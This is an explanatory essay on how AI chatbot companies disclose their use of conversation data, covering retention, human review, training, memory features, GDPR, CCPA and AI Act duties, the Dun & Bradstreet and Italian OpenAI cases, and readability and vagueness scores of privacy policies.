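# Why AI privacy disclosures are hard to understand, and what user-centred explanations of data use require

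## What an AI privacy disclosure is and what it has to explain

An AI privacy disclosure is any text in which the company behind an AI product tells people what it does with their data. The best-known kind is the privacy policy, or privacy notice, a public document in which the company states what personal data it collects, why, and with whom it shares them. Help-centre articles, settings screens and short messages inside the product also contain some of the same information. For chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the data are mostly conversations, in which people share things that no form would ask for.

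An AI privacy disclosure should answer ordinary questions such as "Does this chatbot learn from what I type?" A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and an ordinary conversation doesn't change them. But the company may well use today's conversations to train next year's model. A product that keeps notes on its users and feeds them into later chats will also seem to have learned something, even though the model is the same.

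Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, separates these answers by where the information is held. Parametric memory is what the model's weights retain from training. Contextual memory is the text the model is currently processing, which includes the conversation so far and anything the product has added to it. External memory is what the company stores outside the model, such as logs, user profiles and documents, and the product can copy parts of it back into the context. According to Lin, people who think a chatbot remembers everything and people who think it remembers nothing are both confusing these kinds of memory.

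### The path of one message

Suppose that someone with a free ChatGPT account writes: "I started sertraline three weeks ago and can't sleep. Can I still work nights at the depot?" (Sertraline is an antidepressant.)

The message goes to the provider's servers. There the product combines it with the earlier turns of the conversation, the company's standing instructions and any material it has looked up, and passes the whole text to the model. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Users can't opt out of this step, because the model can't reply without it. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, for example, when a user turns off the Keep Activity setting, which governs saved history and training, Google still keeps that user's chats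 for 72 hours and uses the last 24 hours of them as context for its answers.

A disclosure also has to explain how long the company stores chats. OpenAI keeps an ordinary chat until the user deletes it. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the user's view at once, and the company schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days unless it has already de-identified the chat and detached it from the account, or must keep it for security or legal reasons. A file that the user saved separately remains after the chat is deleted. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, also has a 30-day period, but *How long do you store my data?* says that it keeps chats flagged by its automated systems as breaking the rules for longer, with limits of two years for the text and seven years for the safety scores.

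A 2025 court order gave practical effect to "legal reasons", a phrase that reads like boilerplate. In the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, the court ordered the company to retain consumer ChatGPT content indefinitely, including deleted chats. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) gives 26 September 2025 as the end of that obligation, though in October the company was still storing some data from April to September. OpenAI had to keep the sertraline message even if the user deleted it that June, which was all the interface allowed them to do.

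A person may also read the message. OpenAI says authorised staff and contractors may open a user's content to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, handle legal matters, or improve its models. Opting out of training removes only the last of these reasons. Google has reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats and keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. It detaches chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but the text may still include a name or workplace that the user typed. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a study of six US developers' privacy policies, cites press interviews with contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw identifiable information, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats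 they obtained.

Training on chats means using people's conversations to adjust the parameters of present or future models. OpenAI does this by default on personal ChatGPT plans, but users can turn it off with a switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone", according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. It does not train on chats from business accounts by default. King and colleagues concluded that all six developers appear to train on consumer chats by default, although Amazon's written policies did not mention this, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chat window.

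The switch is an opt-out, a setting or request by which a user refuses a use of data that otherwise happens by default. Whether it covers earlier chats depends on the company. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* promises that new conversations will not be used for training. Anthropic promises to exclude earlier chats from future training as well. Neither opt-out deletes anything, and both have exceptions. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out clicks thumbs-down on a reply, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, so a user who reports poor advice on sertraline this way may release the chat they meant to withhold. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company may use chats it has flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team.

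Once a training run has used the message, deletion meets an obstacle of another kind. During training the model predicts each next token of a text, a program measures the error, and the program then shifts the weights a little so that the true token becomes more probable:

new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient of the error)

The gradient is the direction in which the error grows fastest, so moving the weights the opposite way makes the error smaller. The next step starts from the new weights, and the process repeats through an enormous body of text. The finished model has no entry for the depot worker. What remains of the message is a tiny contribution to numbers that countless other texts also shaped, which is why Lin describes the weights as a lossy compression of the training data. To subtract that contribution exactly, the company would have to know how every later step would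 have gone without it, and the sure way to find out is to train again without the message. Anthropic says that a user who deletes a chat or opts out keeps it out of future training, but that the data stay in training runs already under way and in models already trained.

It is hard to say how much this matters for a single message. Lin notes that most of what a model writes recombines patterns from many sources. But models do sometimes reproduce snippets of their training text, so a company cannot promise that none of that text will ever reappear. Regulators can take the more drastic step of making a company delete its algorithms along with the personal data behind them. King and colleagues count three cases in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has done this, but none involved a large developer of language models.

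A memory feature stores facts from past conversations and feeds them into later ones. This looks like training from the outside, but it doesn't change the model. ChatGPT might save the fact that a user takes sertraline and works nights, then insert it months later into a chat about holidays. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that a saved memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from. To remove the fact, the user has to delete both the memory and the chat, then check for it in the memory summary, saved files and connected apps. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring the fact up less often but doesn't delete the source. Memory and training have separate switches, but while the training switch is on, OpenAI may also train on remembered information.

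The message, or information drawn from it, may also leave the company. When memory is on, ChatGPT can include remembered details in a web search, and King and colleagues quote an OpenAI help page stating that such searches go through outside providers. Third-party services that a user reaches through Gemini process the data under their own privacy policies, and deleting Gemini activity does not delete what other services have saved. Data also flow in from connected services. Disconnecting a calendar or mailbox from ChatGPT stops future access, but according to OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*, conversations that have already used its contents remain until the user deletes them.

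Finally, the message reveals more than its writer stated. Sertraline suggests depression or anxiety, and night work at a depot suggests a range of incomes. *Privacy Control in Conversational LLM Platforms* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Staab and colleagues in which language models inferred people's location, income and gender from patterns in their writing. The study tested what models can do, so it is not evidence that a chatbot company builds such profiles, though Google does list "personalized insights" among the Gemini output that it collects. The usual controls work poorly for inferences. A user can delete a stored inference if the product displays it, but a model can draw the same inference again from any text that remains.

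### How the privacy policy got this job

The system in which a posted document is supposed to inform people of all this is called "notice and consent", and it is older than the web. Susser (2019), in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, traces it to 1973, when a committee of the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare drew up five principles for computerised records. These included bans on secret record systems and on using data for a new purpose without the person's consent. Gellman (2025), in *Fair Information Practices*, describes principles of this kind as the basis of many national privacy laws. The United States passed no general privacy law for business, so it was left to the FTC to press websites to adopt them. In March 1998 FTC staff looked at 674 commercial sites and found that 92% collected personal information, 14% gave any notice of what they did with it, and about 2% had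 a comprehensive privacy policy. In its report that year, in the chapter *Fair Information Practice Principles*, the agency called notice "the most fundamental principle" because people cannot make an informed choice about a practice they have not heard of. A year later the FTC cited a survey by Mary Culnan, a business professor at Georgetown, in which 65.7% of sites posted some privacy statement, though the two surveys used different samples. In 2000 the agency recommended notice, choice, access and security, and dropped the older requirements to specify purposes and keep data reliable. Susser concludes that businesses could then do as they liked with user data if they announced it and users went ahead. The FTC's role was to make sure businesses did what they had announced.

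When regulators can punish a company for breaking its published promises, the company has reason to make promises that are hard to break. The result is a compliance-driven disclosure, a notice that the company writes to meet legal duties and limit liability. Naidu (2018), in *Design Concerns in Creating Privacy Notices*, complains that privacy notices in general have been reduced to "a mere necessity to ensure legal compliance". A data-use explanation, by contrast, describes what happens to a person's data in order to answer that person's questions.

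The same privacy notice can contain both statements too broad to act on and statements specific enough to be useful. Google's Gemini notice lists eight purposes, including to "provide our services", to "develop new services" and to "measure performance", which together seem to cover almost anything Google might want to do with a chat. In the same notice, Google discloses that it keeps reviewed chats for up to three years even when the user deletes their activity. A user could act on that information by not mentioning the sertraline in the chat. Such information can be hard to find, however. To reconstruct the path described above, a ChatGPT user would have to combine details from half a dozen of OpenAI's help articles.

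### Explaining a decision and explaining data use

Researchers in explainable AI have worked for years on making AI systems understandable, but they have mostly not focused on data use. In *Notion of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2023) adopt a standard definition of an explainable system as one that "produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand" for a given audience. "Functioning" here usually means a decision or a prediction. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the example of a model that approves or rejects credit card applications based on salary, age and credit rating. An explanation of the decision might be that the applicant's salary was too low, whereas an explanation of data use would cover who now holds the salary figure, for how long, and whether the bank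 will train its next model on it.

Explaining a decision and explaining data use require different evidence. An engineer can study a bank's credit model to learn why it rejected an applicant, but that won't reveal the bank's retention schedule or its contracts with suppliers. The two can also conflict, since an explanation of a decision may expose personal data from the model or from the records behind it.

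People outside the field do not clearly separate explanations of a system's output from explanations of its data use. Haque and colleagues showed 30 people, in five focus groups, mock recommendations from a shop, a housing site and a film service, and asked what they would want explained. Participants mentioned both the reasons for the recommendations and their own data. They were between 19 and 35 and most were students, so the study cannot show how common the wish for explanations of data use is. None of the scenarios involved a chatbot.

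This research's focus on the audience also applies to privacy disclosures. User-centred explainability means judging an explanation by whether its intended users understand it and can act on it. A disclosure can be accurate in every sentence and still fail that standard if the depot worker comes away believing that deleting the chat has also deleted the memory.

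## What the law requires a notice to say, and why compliance can stop short of understanding

European law already sets a standard close to user-centred explainability. Article 12 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, requires a company to inform people about its use of their data "in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, using clear and plain language". The Article 29 Working Party, the national regulators' joint advisory body, interpreted those words in its *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (2017, revised April 2018), which do not bind courts. Under the guidelines, "intelligible" means that an average member of the intended audience should understand the information. The guidelines add that people should be able to work out the consequences of the data use in advance, so that it does not surprise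 them later.

But the GDPR also lists many things a notice must contain, and a company can include them all without ever finding out whether anyone understood the notice.

### The GDPR's list

Article 13 of the General Data Protection Regulation covers data that a company collects directly from a person, including everything a user types into a chatbot. When it collects the data, the company must give the person up to twelve pieces of information, some of which are required only in certain cases.

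| The company must state | For the depot worker's chat |
|---|---|
| Who it is and how to contact it | The company behind the chatbot |
| How to contact its data protection officer, if it has one | Usually an email address |
| Its purposes, and the legal basis for them | Answering the question, and training future models if the company does that |
| The interest it pursues, if its legal basis is "legitimate interests" | Improving the product, for example |
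| The recipients of the data, or the categories of recipients | Contractors and search providers |
| Transfers outside the EU, and the safeguards for them | Storage on servers in the United States, for example |
| How long it stores the data, or how it decides | 30 days after deletion, with exceptions |
| The rights to see, correct, erase, restrict, move or object to the use of data | How to ask for a copy of the chat |
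| The right to withdraw consent, if the legal basis is consent | How to withdraw it |
| The right to complain to a regulator | The existence of that right |
| Whether the person has to provide the data, and what happens otherwise | Without the message there is no reply |
| Automated decisions with serious effects, their logic and their consequences | Usually none |

Much of this list concerns the company's legal position. No item specifically covers whether a person may read the chat or whether a saved memory lasts longer than the chat, though a full account of purposes, recipients and storage would partly answer these questions. The wording also allows a company to be general. It may give categories of recipients instead of names, and if it cannot state a storage period, it may give the criteria for setting one.

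Article 14 covers data that a company obtains from a source other than the person it is about, such as a public website or another user. If the depot worker names a manager in the chat, the company now holds data about someone who may never have opened the product. It must give that person a similar list, plus the categories of data and their source, within a month at most. The company is exempt if informing the person is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but it must then protect the person's interests in other ways, including by making the information public. The readers of a chatbot's privacy policy therefore include people who don't use the chatbot.

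### A ruling on what counts as an explanation

The last item in the table has led to a ruling from the EU's highest court. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people who ask to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. The firm told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that showed very good credit, which did not help explain the refusal.

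An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough. The firm told CK nothing more, but the city authority enforcing the judgment decided that the firm had complied. CK went to court again, and this time the judges appointed an expert. The expert thought she needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought the firm should give her a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers, so that she could check its answer.

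In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union took a position between the firm's answer and the expert's. It held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy that right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The explanation must let the person understand which of their data went into the decision, and a company can't refuse on the grounds that its system is too complicated to explain. The Court suggested that a national court might accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the firm might have told CK that a few more years at one address would have got her the contract.

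The firm had also invoked trade secrecy. The Court held that a company doing so must show the protected information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access when a trade secret was involved.

The ruling concerns decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Training on chats is not a decision of that kind, and an ordinary chatbot reply rarely is, so the depot worker could not use Article 15(1)(h) to find out about training. But the Court took its demand for concision from Article 12, which also governs ordinary privacy notices. A complete technical description does not adequately explain a credit score if the customer cannot follow it. The same reasoning seems to apply to a complete legal description of what happens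 to a chat, though the Court did not have to decide that point.

### California's categories and the AI Act's labels

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) requires businesses to describe their data practices largely by category. When or before it collects data, a covered business must state the categories of personal information it collects, its purposes, whether it sells or shares the information, and how long it keeps each category or how it decides how long to keep it. Its privacy policy, which it must update every twelve months, must also list the categories of sources the data comes from and the categories of third parties that receive it.

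California's regulations require plain language without legal jargon, but they also require businesses to describe categories of personal information in the statute's own terms, one of which is "audio, electronic, visual, thermal, olfactory, or similar information". A chat about antidepressants and night shifts falls into several of these categories, but a reader would not recognise it from their names. The statute also gives some ordinary words a different meaning. In the CCPA, to "share" information means to pass it to a third party for advertising based on people's activity across different sites and services. A business that sends chats to contractors for review can therefore truthfully state that it does not "share" them, although most readers would take that to mean that nobody else sees them.

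The EU's AI Act adds transparency duties, but most do not concern personal data. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Organisations that use emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it, and those that publish deepfakes must disclose that the material is artificial. Providers of generative systems must mark the output in a machine-readable form. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus regulations* reports that the European Commission proposed a six-month grace period on the marking duty for systems already on the market. The duty to tell people that a high-risk AI system is helping to make a decision about them will come later. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027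 and, for some systems, August 2028.

A company could meet all these duties without telling the depot worker anything about the chat. Article 53 of the AI Act comes closer by requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The Commission's template for that summary has a section on user data, including prompts. A user can learn from it that a company trains on chats in general, but not whether their own chats are included.

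### Complete and concise at once

A company subject to the GDPR must provide everything on the list and also be brief. When the regulators in the Article 29 Working Party were drafting their guidelines, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL, 2018), a think tank with corporate members, asked them to acknowledge this conflict. In the final version, the regulators describe "an inherent tension" between comprehensive information and a concise, intelligible form, and leave each company to decide which information to put first and in how much detail.

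That is hard to reconcile with an earlier paragraph of the same guidelines, in which the regulators hold that all the items in Articles 13 and 14 are equally important. It also leaves the choice to the company, which has the most to lose from a frank opening line. The regulators did set some limits. The first thing a person sees should include the purposes, the company's identity and the person's rights, together with whatever processing has the greatest impact or could surprise them. For complex, technical or unexpected uses of data, the company should also separately spell out the most important consequences. The draft that CIPL commented on called this "best practice", whereas the final text presents it as the regulators' position. Training a language model on someone's health questions seems to be complex, technical and unexpected.

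Many published notices are worded more loosely than the regulators' guidelines recommend. The regulators tell companies to avoid "may", "might", "some", "often" and "possible", and to be ready to show why they could not avoid such a word if they use one. One of their examples of poor practice is "We may use your personal data to develop new services", because a reader can't tell what the services are or how the data will help to develop them. Google's Gemini notice contains almost the same phrase. In the examples of good practice, the company names the data, describes what it does with them and explains why. For example, one says that the company keeps a record of the articles you clicked on and uses it to choose the advertisements you see.

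The guidelines are much less strict about testing, which they leave optional. A company that is unsure whether people will understand its notice "can" try it on a user panel or run a readability test, and it "may wish" to compare several formats before launch. Keeping a record of such tests would help it show that it took its duty seriously. Demonstrably informed consent, which would require a company to show that the person understood the important terms, goes well beyond these guidelines.

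### Why notices grow long and vague

A regulator can often tell that a required item is missing from a privacy notice by reading it, but someone would have to run a survey or an experiment to show that readers failed to understand an item. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of Articles 12 to 14, so the safe course for the lawyer drafting the notice is to include every item that might be required.

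Omitting information from a privacy notice can lead to a large fine. *Why Digital Omnibus puts GDPR ePrivacy at risk* (2025), by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, cites the Irish regulator's €530 million fine against TikTok as a transparency case. Most of the fine was for transferring data to China, but the regulator attributed €45 million to TikTok's notice, which did not name the countries that received the data or explain that staff in China could access it remotely.

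Precise statements carry a different risk, because the FTC can hold a business to them. At OpenAI, the sentence "we delete your chats after 30 days" would have been false for several months of 2025, while the court order in the New York Times case was in force. A drafter who adds "unless we must keep them for legal reasons" protects the company from the regulator and from unforeseen court orders. The exception is true and sensible, but after a dozen like it, the reader no longer knows what will happen to an ordinary chat.

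Stating purposes broadly can spare a company from having to notify users later. Article 13(3) obliges a company to inform people before it uses their data for a new purpose. The regulators expect it to do so well in advance and in a message devoted to the change, and they consider it unfair to tell users to keep checking the policy for updates. A company that had said it collected chats only to answer them would have to contact every user before training on those chats, and many would object. A company whose notice already mentioned "developing new services" could argue that the purpose had not changed. The regulators' own examples count against that argument, but it may take years for anyone to test it.

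Companies with users in many countries also combine the lists in one notice. Readers in California have to scroll past details about data protection officers and transfer safeguards, and readers in France have to scroll past a table of California's data categories. Separate regional notices would each be shorter, but the company would have to keep them consistent and users would have to find the right one.

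A careful lawyer therefore has good reason to write a long, hedged notice. But a particular notice may be vague for another reason, for example because the company has not decided what it will do with the data.

### The case for the complete document

Companies still have reason to keep the long document. *Privacy Statements Under the GDPR* (2019), a law review article, treats the privacy statement as a detailed factual account of how an organisation applies its policies, with all the essential information in one place. Few ordinary users want this, but other people need it. Because Amazon's written policies were supposed to be complete, King and colleagues could report that they failed to mention training on chats, whereas the same gap in a three-line summary would have meant nothing. A journalist can compare this year's policy with last year's, and a court can hold a company to a fixed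 text. People like the depot worker's manager, who never see the chatbot's screens, may have nowhere else to look.

The Article 29 Working Party likewise wants the entire text available in one document or one place. To reconcile brevity with completeness, it proposes a layered notice, in which a short summary links to fuller detail. The full text can then be thorough, since nobody has to read it from end to end. The layers must not contradict each other.

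This answers the complaint about length, and companies that blame the GDPR for their long notices have a weak case. It does less to prevent vagueness. A summary that reads "we use your content to improve our services" is short, consistent with the full policy and useless to someone deciding whether to mention an antidepressant. The company also has to know which uses of data would surprise people before it can put them first, and it can't learn that from the statute.

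### Italy's case against OpenAI

The best-known attempt to enforce these duties against a chatbot company began in March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy after a data breach at ChatGPT. The Garante suspended the ban on 11 April and ordered OpenAI to run a campaign in the main Italian media by mid-May explaining how ChatGPT processes data. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, a decision made public that December. According to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, the Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had "violated the principle of transparency and the related information obligations towards users". OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate" and said it would appeal.

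One of the five groups of charges concerned shortcomings in the privacy policy, under Articles 5, 12 and 13. The others were the missing legal basis, the failure to notify the Garante of the breach, the lack of age checks, and the failure to run the campaign the Garante had ordered in 2023. The Garante punished the company with a fine and an order to run a new six-month public information campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online.

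OpenAI won its appeal on 18 March 2026, when the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, annulled the whole decision because the Garante had no power to make it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the regulator of the country where it has its main establishment. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary, and on 15 February 2024 the Irish regulator confirmed that it was the lead authority. The Garante had opened its formal proceedings three weeks earlier, and argued that it could still punish breaches that were over by the time Ireland took charge. The judge disagreed, holding that a change of establishment moves the case at any time before an authority adopts a final decision, whatever kind of breach it concerns. Other national regulators had already sent their OpenAI files to the Irish regulator.

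OpenAI had raised ten grounds of appeal, the sixth of which disputed the transparency findings. As the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* explains, the court considered only the first ground and treated the rest as absorbed by it. The judgment does not rule on the substance of the Garante's decision, although Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes it as overturning that substance. The case therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI's policy was good enough. The forum also notes that the Garante has removed the decision from its website, so companies can't easily use it as a guide to what a regulator would fault.

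### The 2026 review and the proposed exemption

On 19 March 2026, the day after the Rome ruling, European regulators announced that 25 data protection authorities would examine how organisations comply with Articles 12, 13 and 14, according to the EDPB's *CEF 2026* (2026). (The European Data Protection Board, or EDPB, replaced the Article 29 Working Party in 2018.) Each authority chooses between formal enforcement and a fact-finding exercise, which it can follow up later. The organisations come from different sectors, and Brandenburg's authority is concentrating on recruitment agencies, so the results may contain little about chatbots. The authorities planned to compare their findings in the second half of 2026 and then draft a joint report. The report on the previous year's action, which covered the right to erasure, came out the following year, and the same timing would put this one in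 2027.

The duty to inform is itself under negotiation. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) proposed amendments to the GDPR and several other laws. It is separate from the AI Act amendment that took effect in July 2026. Article 13 of the GDPR already exempts a company from telling people what they already know. The proposal would also exempt some companies that could reasonably *assume* that people knew. Mondaq's *Digital package on simplification* explains that the company would need a "clear and circumscribed relationship" with the person, and reasonable grounds to assume that the person knew its identity, contact details, purposes and legal basis. Its activity also must not be data-intensive.

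EDRi objected that transparency would become optional, and that people who don't know what data a company holds can't use their rights to see or erase it. The objection is weaker for chatbots, because a company that stores millions of people's conversations could hardly deny that its activity is data-intensive. The proposal's assumption is still risky, because many people hold the misconceptions about chatbot memory that Lin describes, and a company that assumed its users understood the product would often be wrong.

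The member states have since rejected parts of the package. A compromise text leaked early in 2026 dropped the Commission's changes to the definition of personal data and to the structure of the rules on automated decisions, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments settled their negotiating position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It keeps the existing definition of personal data and clarifies the lawful use of such data to train AI, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament still had to agree its own position before it could negotiate a final text with the Council. Until then, anyone writing a notice for European users has to work from Articles 12 to 14 as the EU adopted them in 2016.

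## Measuring how hard a notice is to read

The European regulators do not specify a method or a pass mark for the readability test they suggest. The usual measurements don't require readers, so one person can work out a notice's length, reading time, readability score and vagueness score in an afternoon. These numbers are useful for comparing two versions of a notice or two companies' notices, but they are much worse at showing whether anyone understood what they read. A writer can improve the readability and vagueness scores by adding a few full stops, without making the notice any clearer.

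### Choosing the documents and counting the words

The word count depends on which documents are counted. Companies spread the information across the policy, help articles and product screens, so anyone measuring a notice should record the product, country, account type and date, then list every document a user with that account would need.

Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, describe a thorough way to build such a list. They browsed each company's website, went through its site map in the Wayback Machine (an archive of old web pages), and searched Google for the company or model name plus "privacy policy" to catch anything they had missed. For eleven language model developers, they found 10 privacy policies and 52 supplementary documents, including 24 help articles from Anthropic. They left out cookie policies,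 usage policies, privacy centres and summaries. Those exclusions suit a study of legal texts, but a study of what users see should keep the summaries, which users are more likely to read.

Companies also move text between documents. In February 2025 xAI, the developer of Grok, moved the section on European privacy rights from its main policy to an addendum. Mistral, a French developer, moved its material on outside service providers to a separate "Trust Center". This shortens the main policy, but the user has just as much to read, so separate counts for the main policy and the whole set of documents are worth reporting.

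After removing menus and footers and counting the words that remain, the estimate of reading time is a single division:

minutes = words ÷ words read per minute

The estimates below assume a reading speed of 238 words per minute, the same speed used by NordVPN, which sells privacy software and has published several counts of this kind. Someone who reads at 150 words per minute, because the text is difficult or in their second language, needs over 50% more time.

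### The Flesch-Kincaid grade

A readability score is a number computed from sentence and word length that estimates the schooling needed to read a text. Adhikari, Das and Dewri (2025), in *Natural Language Processing of Privacy Policies*, name seven formulas that researchers have applied to privacy policies. One of the most widely used is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which expresses difficulty as a grade in the US school system:

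grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Grade 12 is the last year of high school, and grades 13 to 16 correspond to the four years of a bachelor's degree.

Take a passage of 100 words in 4 sentences, with 170 syllables. It has 25 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word, so its grade is

0.39 × 25 + 11.8 × 1.7 − 15.59 = 9.75 + 20.06 − 15.59 = 14.2

which is the second year of college. Now suppose an editor cuts the passage into 8 sentences without changing a word. The syllables stay the same, but each sentence has only 12.5 words on average:

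0.39 × 12.5 + 11.8 × 1.7 − 15.59 = 4.88 + 20.06 − 15.59 = 9.3

The passage's score has dropped five grades, to a level the formula treats as suitable for a 15-year-old. Shorter sentences often help because the reader has less to hold in mind. But a reader who doesn't know what "de-identified" means still won't understand it in the shorter version.

The result also depends on how the software handles lists, which are common in privacy policies. Suppose a policy lists twelve kinds of data on separate lines, each five words long with no full stop. A program that treats the whole list as one sentence counts 60 words per sentence, while one that treats each line as a sentence counts 5. Their grades for the same list differ by 0.39 × 55, or about 21. Tom's Guide's *87% of VPN privacy policies are too complex for the average American* warns that the checker it used, Hemingway Editor, sometimes counts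 list items and headings as sentences. No rule for handling lists is perfect, but whoever measures the documents should state one and apply it to all of them.

### The vagueness score

The vagueness score is the share of sentences that contain at least one hedging word, such as "may" or "sometimes". Tao and colleagues took these words from a published list of "obfuscating" adjectives and adverbs. They reduced the listed words and the words of each policy to their stems, so that different endings would match, and counted the sentences with a match.

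A word list can't distinguish between different uses of a word. If the list includes "may", the score will count "You may delete your chats at any time", which gives the user permission and commits the company to allowing it. It will also count "A reviewer may read your chat", which is accurate when reviewers read only some chats.

Splitting sentences also lowers the vagueness score. Suppose each of the 4 sentences in the passage above contains one hedging word, giving a score of 100%. After the editor splits the passage into 8 sentences, only 4 of them contain a hedging word and the score falls to 50%, although the company has promised nothing more than before. It is therefore sensible to report hedging words per 100 words as well, since that number doesn't change when someone adds full stops.

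### What the scores leave out

People normally apply the Flesch-Kincaid formula to longer passages. Scoring single sentences with it is a misuse, but it shows clearly what affects the score.

| Sentence | Grade |
|---|---|
| See our help pages to learn more. | 0.6 |
| We use your chats to tune the model's weights. | 1.0 |
| We may use your personal data to develop new services. | 8.4 |
| Google keeps reviewed conversations for up to three years, even if you delete your Gemini Apps activity. | 11.2 |

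The sentence about weights scores at a six-year-old's reading level because its words are short, but most adults don't know that a model has weights or what tuning them would mean for their chats. The sentence about help pages scores even lower, because the score doesn't count the pages the user then has to read. The sentence about Google's reviewed chats is the only one of the four that could help someone decide what to type, yet it scores almost three grades worse than the third sentence, which is the European regulators' example of poor practice.

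Other formulas, such as Dale-Chall, count the words that are missing from a list of familiar ones. Dale-Chall therefore penalises "de-identified" more reliably than a syllable count does, but it misses familiar words used in an unfamiliar sense, such as "train" or the California statute's "share". Incogni's *Gen AI and LLM Data Privacy Ranking 2026* (2026), from a company that sells data-removal services, applied the formula to the privacy policies behind 13 AI platforms and placed all of them at college-graduate level. Its researchers still found some policies noticeably easier to follow than others. They rated OpenAI's the easiest, largely because of its extensive question-and-answer section, and criticised Google, Microsoft and Meta for broad policies that leave people unsure which practices apply to the AI product. A Dale-Chall score doesn't reflect how a policy is organised or how broad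 it is.

These formulas also cannot detect when the company has left out a fact. If Google deleted its sentence about the three years, its notice would be shorter and quicker to read.

The measures can also conflict. Tao and colleagues point out that a company may add technical nouns and further description to make its policy less vague, which makes it harder to read. A higher grade might therefore reflect a more informative text, and only a comprehension test, with questions that have known right answers, would show whether the added detail helped readers more than the added difficulty hindered them.

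### How the policies of AI companies compare

Tao and colleagues provide the fullest set of measurements for chatbots. They analysed 74 versions of nine companies' privacy policies, dating from February 2021 to August 2025. For Google and Meta, they collected only the AI-specific supplements rather than the main policies, which cover each company's entire business. For comparison, they used earlier studies of general software, meaning websites, mobile apps and other programs not built on language models.

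| Measure | Language-model companies | General software |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length | 3,346 words | 2,178 words (2019) |
| Median length | 2,901 words | 1,522 words (2019) |
| Median Flesch-Kincaid grade | 14.77 (2023), 15.66 (2024), 15.74 (2025) | 13.2 (2019) |
| Sentences with a hedging word | 81% (2023), 76% (2024), 75% (2025) | 72% (2021) |

The reading level is the clearest problem. A grade of 15.74 corresponds to the third or fourth year of college, while the average American reads at a seventh- or eighth-grade level, according to Tom's Guide. No plausible adjustment for list items or the sample would close that gap.

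Whether these policies are worse than other companies' policies is less clear. The 2019 figures predate the chatbot era, and Tao and colleagues present them as a historical yardstick, not as a control group. They used older figures because many ordinary companies have added AI features since 2022 and would no longer provide a clean comparison. But the difference between the columns therefore reflects both being an AI company and six more years of change. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) cites the research behind the 2019 baseline as finding that privacy policies had already become longer, more complex and harder to read over more than two decades.

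Prominent companies also tend to have longer policies than obscure ones. The 2019 baseline comes from a very large collection of website policies, whereas Tao and colleagues chose well-known developers. They also cite a mean of 3,200 words for popular software in 2018. The AI companies' policies are less than 5% longer than that mean, compared with 54% longer than the 2019 baseline.

The evidence for a difference in reading level is somewhat stronger. The median grade for general software policies rose from 11.9 in 2000 to 13.2 in 2019, and at the same pace it would have reached about 13.6 by 2025, two grades below the AI companies' policies. But the baseline depends on which policies are collected. *LADFA* (Yuan, Matyunin and colleagues, 2026) cites a mean of 13.6 for 50,000 policies from popular English-language websites and a mean of 14.87 for about a million policies. If the second is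 the right comparison, the AI companies' policies are less than one grade harder.

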